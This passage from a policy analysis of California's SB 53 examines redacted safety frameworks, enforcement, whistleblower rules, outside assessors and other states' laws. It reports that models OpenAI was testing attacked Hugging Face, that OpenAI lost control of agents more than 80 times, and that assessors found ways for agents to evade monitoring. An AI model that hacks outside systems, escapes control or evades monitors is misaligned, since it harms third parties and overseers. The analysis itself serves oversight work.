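The result is less certain for the training method in passage 1. If the method turned out to have been public already, Tamarack would have had no trade secret to protect. Tamarack could still argue that SB 53 never required the framework to describe the method, so if the framework would comply without the passage, redacting it can't make the framework noncompliant. The Attorney General could reply that a compliant document has to satisfy the whole section, including the limit on redactions. Tamarack has the better argument about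 the framework's content, but the Attorney General's reading is also consistent with the text, and no court has decided the question.

A missing or useless notice is easier to penalize. It breaks a rule about the published document, so the Attorney General could prove the violation from the public copy without reading the redacted text.

If a dispute depended on the redacted text, the developer would probably have to prove that the redaction was necessary, because California courts generally place that burden on whoever relies on an exception and because the developer has the evidence. SB 53 leaves open whether ten improper redactions in one framework count as ten violations or one.

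The Attorney General may also run out of time to seek a penalty for a redaction. California generally allows one year to sue for a statutory penalty payable to the state, and SB 53 does not set a longer period. A developer might therefore have to keep the redacted text for four years after that deadline has passed, although each new version that repeats the redaction could restart the year.

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) may fill some of these gaps. It prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so the Attorney General can use it to sue over violations of other statutes, within four years. SB 53's penalty clause authorizes only monetary penalties, and only against large developers. Under the UCL, a judge can also order a company to change its conduct, which might include publishing text it had no right to redact. The UCL also covers smaller frontier developers, who could object that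 the Legislature chose not to penalize them. But SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, and courts usually allow a UCL claim unless another statute bars it or permits the conduct.

### How the state fared with OpenAI

The best-known attempt to obtain a frontier developer's internal records concerns security incidents, not a redacted framework. It followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing internally. According to the Attorney General of California, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

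OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The announcement was voluntary because the attack apparently fell outside SB 53's reporting duty.

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not an incident in which a model damaged only its own developer's systems.

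A victim can sometimes correct or complete a developer's account of an incident. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the July incident didn't affect customer data, while Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement might have concluded that no company's customers were affected.

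Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The California Department of Justice said the investigation covered incidents that resulted from the operations of OpenAI and its models, and that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The subpoena sought more detail about the security of the models and the risks they pose, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

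Less than seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. In its announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also highlights the accusation that OpenAI stonewalled state investigations.

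In the complaint, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with some public information, blog posts, and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". Those communications described only selected incidents, and in general terms. The state says OpenAI refused to detail all the incidents it knew about, although it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint contrasts this figure with 27 incidents OpenAI had made public. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard of only about a third of them.

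OpenAI disputes the account in these allegations. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports published since the incident, and said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

SB 53's redaction clause could not justify the redactions in OpenAI's answers, because it applies only to documents a developer publishes to comply with the law. A company that redacts its answer to a subpoena needs some other basis, such as legal privilege or a claim that the missing words are irrelevant. OpenAI had already sent these communications to somebody outside the company, which weakens any claim that they are secret unless the recipients had promised confidentiality.

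A developer that receives a subpoena for its unredacted framework could resist in the same ways. Its position would be weaker, though, because the Attorney General would be asking for a specific document that SB 53 requires the company to keep, whereas much of the dispute with OpenAI is over how many incidents there were and what records describe them.

The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the documents, because each side in a California civil case can demand relevant records from the other and a judge can resolve any disputes. Most of that material stays private. But if a party relies on a document at trial or in a motion on the merits, it is open to the public by default under court rules. A judge may seal it only after finding an interest that overrides public access, and must seal no more than necessary. A court could therefore make a redacted passage public over the developer's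 objection.

The suit asks the court to end the alleged practices and to order the surrender of profits, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The penalty per violation is far below SB 53's maximum, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. In consumer cases, courts have sometimes counted one for each person misled.

### What covered employees may reveal

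A covered employee may have written the missing passage or run the test it describes, and so could know at once that a notice is false. For example, Tamarack says in its notice for passage 3 that it found no public source for the virology instructions. An evaluator who had found them in a textbook would know that this is false.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who takes such information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. An unnecessary redaction could be a violation even if the redacted material is harmless, so the employee doesn't have to show that anybody is in danger.

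A developer may not use a policy or contract, including an ordinary confidentiality agreement, to prevent these disclosures. SB 53 protects the disclosure of "information" and makes no exception for trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act adds an immunity for individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Tamarack's evaluator could therefore show the Attorney General the redacted text. An employee who copied the company's entire archive would take a much greater risk, because neither law clearly protects someone who takes far more than the complaint requires. SB 53 also does not permit an employee to reveal classified information to someone without clearance.

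SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who discloses the redacted passage to the public, for example by giving it to a newspaper, even if the redaction was plainly unlawful. The public also can't use the CPRA to obtain a report made to the Attorney General.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee who uses it needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates a danger or a violation. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. A complaint about a redaction could therefore reach the board before anyone outside the company hears of it, which would give the company a chance to restore the redacted words and republish the document.

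If the developer punishes the employee, SB 53 makes a lawsuit easier for the employee to win. The employee has to show that the protected report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can block a firing while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

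A web editor told to black out a paragraph would not qualify as a covered employee under SB 53. But the law leaves in place section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older whistleblower statute that protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. An unjustified redaction is a violation, so the statute covers reports of one, though employees outside the safety teams may have no protection under either law if they report a danger that breaks no rule. A company lawyer who approved the redaction is in a harder position, because professional duties of confidentiality restrict what she may tell the state about her client.

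### Why contractors have less protection

Contractors are not covered employees, and section 1102.5 generally doesn't protect them either. This leaves out many people who could recognise a bad redaction, such as freelance specialists who write test questions and outside firms that try to break into a developer's systems. The firm that took the weights out of Tamarack's Columbus data centre, for example, would know exactly what the company removed from passage 2.

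The act includes no explanation for limiting the protection to employees. Its predecessor, SB 1047, had included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the relevant risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces SB 53's limits to late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards the bill's critics had sought. One possible reason is that the main remedies, such as blocking a dismissal, suit employees. But a developer can also end or refuse to renew a contract, so this doesn't explain why contractors should have no protection at all.

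The federal trade-secret immunity covers contractors as well as employees. If a contractor reported a suspected violation to the Attorney General in confidence, the immunity would defeat a misappropriation claim, but it wouldn't help the contractor win back lost work.

### Outside assessors

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to hire outside assessors, let them read its unredacted documents, or disclose whether they did. Assessors read confidential material on terms they negotiate with the company.

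METR now has much broader access at Anthropic than when it read the unredacted pilot report. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The six have similar day-to-day access but not the same authority. Bank examiners work for the government and the bank can't send them away, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

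METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire have agreements to work as embedded assessors at OpenAI, which announced the terms in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports and ask for a delay in publication. A short delay is reasonable while a company fixes a security flaw that a report describes. The power to redact is more worrying, because "confidential information" is not limited to trade secrets.

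Assessors have published unwelcome findings under such arrangements. Before OpenAI announced those agreements, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also said that when the testing began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. Publishing these findings shows some independence, although the researchers were testing a monitoring system and weren't checking redactions.

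An assessor who has read the full text can tell the public something useful about redactions without revealing them. METR's count of five missing passages in an earlier Anthropic report is a start, but a count can't show whether the company was right to remove them. A fuller statement might read:

> We read all five redacted passages. Four describe security controls, and we agree with their removal. The fifth contains a test result that we think the company could have published. None of the five changes our view of the overall risk.

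Readers would then know how much the redactions matter, and the company's secrets would be safe. But the company may be able to redact the assessor's report too. It could remove the sentence about the fifth passage on the ground that even this brief description is confidential. The company and the assessor could prevent this by agreeing in advance that the company may redact the details supporting the assessor's verdict on its redactions, but never the verdict itself.

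SB 53's whistleblower rules don't protect assessors, because they are not the developer's employees. An assessor who objects to a redaction could tell the Attorney General confidentially, but might lose access to the company. The Attorney General could also subpoena the assessor's notes and copies.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Access to the full text | What triggers a check | Independence from the developer | What the public may learn |
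|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General's subpoena | Can demand it and ask a court to enforce the demand; classified text is probably out of reach | The office's own decision, perhaps after a complaint or incident | High | Possibly a bare conclusion; confidentiality rules protect the text |
| Lawsuit by the Attorney General | Each side can demand relevant records, and a judge settles disputes | A suspected violation serious enough to sue over | High; a judge decides | Court filings and rulings, possibly including the text unless the judge seals it |
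| Covered employee | May already know the text from work | Reasonable cause to believe there is a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger | Depends on the developer for a job, with legal protection against retaliation | Very little directly; the Attorney General's annual figures are anonymous |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic's agreement | Anthropic can't veto reports but controls access | METR's reports, with any narrow redactions Anthropic requires |
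| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | OpenAI's agreement | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI controls access | Their reports, possibly delayed and without information OpenAI considers confidential |

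## Arguments over how much should be public

Under SB 53, outside assessors can see a developer's confidential text only if the developer agrees, and the Attorney General must use investigative powers to obtain it. Earlier drafts included stronger checks and several additional public disclosures, but lawmakers removed them while businesses, safety advocates and the Newsom administration argued over the bill.

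### How the line moved between drafts

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the public and the Attorney General redacted records and let the Attorney General request the full versions. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 did not include a right to unredacted copies, but it required companies to publish far more than the final law does. The table compares the text that the Assembly committee endorsed that month with the law Newsom signed.

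| Subject | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety document | Describes testing procedures, safeguards and other subjects "in specific detail" | Describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects |
| Risk assessments of released models | Published results, with the reasoning behind them | Published summaries |
| Outside assessors | Their access, their independence, and any limits the company put on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
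| Risk assessments of internal use | Published, with redactions | Summaries sent to Cal OES in confidence |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030, with a summary for the Attorney General | None |
| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | Reported to the state | Not reportable |
| A model's first crossing of a danger threshold | Reported to the state | Not reportable |

The amendments barely changed the redaction clause, keeping the same grounds, duty to explain and five-year retention period, but they reduced what companies had to publish. Under the July text, Tamarack would have had to describe its testing procedures in detail, so its lawyer would have found it harder to avoid a redaction by writing a vaguer sentence. Companies' frameworks would probably have contained more redactions, each with a notice, and fewer unmarked omissions.

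The July draft also defined critical safety incidents more broadly. Its definition included a loss of control that damaged property, even intangible property, so it might have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

The public-records exemption was a late addition. When the bill reached the committee in July, it would have had companies send incident reports to the Attorney General with no special protection from the CPRA. The committee amended it to exempt incident reports, employee reports and audit summaries. The committee also added the annual anonymised report and the power to share reports within government, because it worried that decision-makers outside the Attorney General's office would otherwise overlook serious risks. The exemption for internal-use reports was added in September, when the bill stopped making those reports public.

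Lawmakers dropped the audits before 5 September, when they made most of the other changes. Six days later, the committee held a hearing on the new text and allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener explains that companies would now send their internal-use assessments to Cal OES confidentially instead of publishing them. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the Newsom administration and other stakeholders. No legislator asked why the assessments needed to be secret, and the committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1.

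### The business case for asking for less

In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the words "specific detail". It compared publishing a company's methods for securing model weights to a bank posting its camera locations and guard routines online. The coalition also argued that a detailed protocol could commit a company to one safeguard even after it found a better one.

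The bank comparison is somewhat unfair because the July bill would have let a company redact the equivalent of the camera locations. The concern about outdated safeguards is more persuasive. A developer could have changed its protocol and published a justification within 30 days, but having to explain every technical change gives a company a reason to make fewer. The Legislature largely accepted the coalition's position by requiring only a description of the company's approach.

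Business groups also objected to the duty to explain redactions. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, warned that describing the "character and justification" of a redaction could itself expose a business strategy or a weakness. In September, the Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that it would be better not to require sensitive information at all than to require it and make companies justify removing it.

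This argument has some merit. Tamarack's lawyer could easily have written a notice that directed a thief to the fault in the backup system. If the law did not require that information, Tamarack would need neither the notice nor an archive of its most sensitive passages. But SB 53 already allows a vaguer notice where a full explanation would do harm. Someone would also have to decide which subjects are too sensitive for required disclosure. The security of model weights, for example, involves many sensitive details, but readers have good reason to want some account of it.

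The coalition also asked in July for a wider redaction clause covering "other confidential or proprietary information". Lawmakers refused, so a company can't redact a test result just because it is embarrassing. Businesses still got much of the practical benefit, because they can omit most sensitive material rather than redact it.

The three associations also objected to the summaries of internal use, calling the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warning that Cal OES would need "ironclad safeguards" against criminals and foreign adversaries. They cited the working group's advice on disclosing vulnerabilities carefully, but that advice is about warning those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else, and it doesn't suggest keeping the information from a government office.

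The security concern is still serious. In January 2024, hackers broke into an online tool that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, used to collect chemical plants' assessments of their own vulnerabilities. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken data, but it warned the plants that the hackers might have seen their submissions. Cal OES's portal could hold comparable information about every large AI developer, including which unreleased models are dangerous and which controls have failed.

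A thief would usually learn more by breaking into the developer's systems, which hold the full assessments and the models. The developer also writes the summary and can leave out technical details that Cal OES doesn't need. The state could reduce the risk of theft further by reading the most sensitive material at the company's offices and keeping only its own conclusions. That would take more staff than collecting files through a portal, and it would leave officials with fewer records to consult if an incident happened later.

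### Evidence that only the companies hold

The main argument for disclosure is that developers know more about their models' dangers than anyone else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares developers with tobacco companies, which had internal evidence that smoking was harmful long before they admitted it. Much of that evidence became public in the 1990s through leaks and lawsuits. The report argues that AI developers' evidence should reach policymakers and outside experts sooner.

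The tobacco comparison supports requiring companies to disclose what they find, but it doesn't show that all of it needs to be public. A health official with access to the tobacco companies' research could have acted on it even if it had stayed confidential. But officials can ignore a warning or lack the power to respond, and outside scientists may notice something officials missed. The argument is strongest for conclusions about danger, which are seldom trade secrets, and weaker for details of how a product is made.

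It also exposes a weakness in SB 53. A tobacco company's summary of its cancer research would have been much less useful than the research itself, and under SB 53 a company that wanted to play down a danger would write its own summary of the evidence for both the public and Cal OES. The ban on misleading statements should deter outright deception, but an official who sees only the summary will have trouble detecting it.

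Supporters also argued that disclosure helps careful companies compete. Anthropic, which backed the bill, wrote that without it developers could face growing pressure to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The working group expected public, verified disclosures to create a "race to the top", because outsiders would notice if a company fell behind. Outsiders can only notice this if they can compare companies, which the July bill would have made easier by requiring reasons and specific procedures. Two companies can satisfy the signed law with similar general statements, even if one tests its models far more thoroughly.

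### Whether confidentiality makes reporting fuller

Supporters of confidential filing argue that companies will be more candid if newspapers and rivals can't read their reports. No study has tested this for AI, and results from other industries are mixed.

Denmark provides some of the best evidence for keeping safety reports confidential. Its air traffic controllers had been reluctant to report mistakes, partly because they could be punished and partly because journalists could obtain the reports under the country's freedom-of-information law. In 2001, Denmark made reporting mandatory, confidential and non-punitive. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from the Global Aviation Information Network, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

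Such a large rise is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Denmark made the reports confidential and removed the threat of punishment at the same time, so the figures can't isolate the effect of confidentiality. SB 53 offers confidentiality without immunity, so a developer's lawyer may worry more about enforcement by the Attorney General than about press coverage.

Incidents can go unreported even when reports are confidential. Staff at American hospitals report patient injuries through internal systems that the public generally can't see. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department found that these systems had missed 86% of the harmful events in a sample of Medicare patients. A major reason was that staff didn't think the events counted as reportable harm. SB 53 could have a similar problem, because a developer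 must decide whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" before it knows whether to report it.

The Food and Drug Administration's handling of medical device reports shows how confidentiality can hide safety problems. For years, the agency let some manufacturers file certain malfunction reports in a database that the public couldn't search. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (2019), by Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News, found that the database had received at least 1.1 million reports since 2016. In 2016, the public database showed 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one had nearly 10,000. Surgeons who checked the public figures would have badly underestimated the problem. After the story, the agency closed the programme and released the data.

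Manufacturers reported in large numbers while the database was hidden, as supporters of confidentiality would predict. However, the programme also let them file many reports together in a brief summary, so convenience may explain much of the volume. Carmakers still report crashes involving automated vehicles because the law requires it, even though the federal road-safety agency publishes their names.

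These cases suggest that whether a company files a report depends mostly on the legal duty, the penalties and how clearly the law defines a reportable incident. Confidentiality probably matters more for how much the company writes. If so, California could name the companies that file reports without receiving many fewer, as long as it kept their accounts of what went wrong private. If filing would put a company's name in the news, though, the company might argue that an incident was too minor to count, so the definition would have to leave less room for judgment.

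### Judging a regulator whose evidence is secret

Critics of confidential filing worry about the state as well as the companies. The public can't tell whether Cal OES reads the reports carefully. If a company sends a summary describing a dangerous internal model and Cal OES does nothing, nobody outside the office may ever know.

The usual reply is that elected officials can supervise Cal OES on the public's behalf. That works fairly well for incident reports, which Cal OES can share with the Legislature and must count in its annual report, but poorly for internal-use summaries, which SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to share or count. Legislators can question officials at a hearing, but they would need to know what to ask.

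Independent audits would have given the public somewhat more assurance. The auditors could have read everything a company produced to comply with the law, including redacted passages. In July 2025, the Assembly committee compared a company assessing its own safety to a student grading his own exam. It also noted concerns that there were too few qualified AI auditors, which is why the audits would not have begun until 2030. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee added the audit requirement despite renewed objections from the technology industry.

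Even those audits would have been mostly secret. The company would have kept the full report, and the summary for the Attorney General would have been exempt from the CPRA. The public would have seen only anonymised information and would not have learned which companies had failed to follow their protocols.

Cal OES can answer much of the criticism by publishing how many summaries it receives, how many its staff review, how quickly they review them and how often they ask companies for more information. None of these figures would reveal a trade secret. They would show whether staff are reviewing the summaries, though not whether they make good decisions.

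### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other governments require many of the same companies to disclose similar information. SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, while the European Union developed its own approach.

| Jurisdiction | What the public gets | What the authority gets | Protection from records requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Complete exemption for both |
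| New York, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks | Incident reports within 72 hours | At least the general exemption for trade secrets and records that would cause substantial competitive injury |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks | Incident reports; independent audits begin in 2028 | At least the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information |
| European Union, for companies that sign the code of practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Full frameworks, full model reports and reports of serious incidents | Case-by-case exceptions, some of which a public interest can override |

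New York's RAISE Act originally would have given officials more access. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and let the Attorney General and the state's emergency-services division request a copy redacted only where federal law required it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already handles banks' confidential records.

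*New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish frameworks and can face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The 2025 bill set the maximum at $10 million. New York gives developers much less time to report an incident than California does, so its officials may receive a less complete account.

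Illinois has adopted the independent audit requirement that California dropped. Its law, SB 315, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who has to verify that a company follows its framework will normally need the unredacted version, so the audits could become a regular check on redactions, which California doesn't have. Their value to the public will depend on how much of the results anyone may publish.

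The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the regulator the most information and the public comparatively little. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must give the European Commission's AI Office its full framework within five business days of approving it. It must also supply a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security laws require. The company publishes summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and it may remove "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets.

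Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use its powers under the act to demand documents and evaluate models itself.

Someone who wants a company's full framework can ask the Commission for it under the EU's access-to-documents regulation. The Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure", and it must release any part that no exception covers. The AI Act's confidentiality rules make a successful request unlikely, but the requester can still argue that the public needs the information. SB 53's exemption does not allow that argument.

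EU officials can therefore compare the full and public versions of a document without first suspecting a violation, whereas California has no routine way to check what is missing from the published version. But the EU's approach also makes the public more dependent on officials, and it gives readers a weaker right to a published document than California's law does.

These laws will also affect one another. If a company publishes a detail to satisfy New York, it can no longer redact that detail in California as a trade secret. A company that sends its full framework to Brussels will find it harder to argue that showing the same text to California's Attorney General is too burdensome, although it could still worry that the text might be stolen from one more place.

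### The proposals of 2026

Most of the changes that people proposed in 2026 would give more information to government and leave the public's share about the same.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The last concern bears on secrecy because, if a company's most capable models spend months improving their successors before anyone outside can use them, the public transparency reports will arrive late. The internal-use summaries will then become the most important documents SB 53 requires, even though the fewest people are allowed to read them.

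The study discloses that some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an advisory group member, is at OpenAI.

Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI wants lawmakers to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". Its proposal to cover models still in training, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, could send many more reports to Cal OES. The existing exemption would automatically cover these reports if the Legislature widened the definition of a critical safety incident. But if it created a separate category, the reports would be open to CPRA requests unless lawmakers also wrote a new exemption and justified it with findings.

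A carefully written bill would widen the definition and require Cal OES to publish the number of reports in each category once the totals are large enough to protect individual companies.

LaRoche (2026) identifies a different problem in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*: state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. A duty to preserve logs and test results would make it easier to check a confidential report without publishing any of it. It would also help investigators find errors in a developer's first account by comparing it with the original records.

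Governor Newsom has proposed going beyond disclosure. He had earlier rejected a tougher law, but in September he issued the order that led to the state's latest proposals (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans*, 2026). In November, he announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

Mandatory security standards could reduce how much sensitive detail the public needs. At present, developers can choose their own level of security, so outsiders have to examine a developer's description to judge whether its level is adequate. If the law set a minimum, the state could announce whether a company had met it without revealing any security controls. But the public would be relying on the state's judgment, so people would need to see the standard, the testing method and each company's result. If the results were confidential, critics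 would have the same objection they have now.

California could improve the checking of redactions with a smaller change, by giving the Attorney General the right to request unredacted copies, as SB 1047 would have done. Developers already have to keep the redacted text, so this would add little work for them. Providing copies only on request would also avoid the large new store of secrets that a filing requirement would create. The Attorney General could already get most of this text with a subpoena, but an express right would allow routine spot checks and remove much of the dispute over whether a company has to comply.
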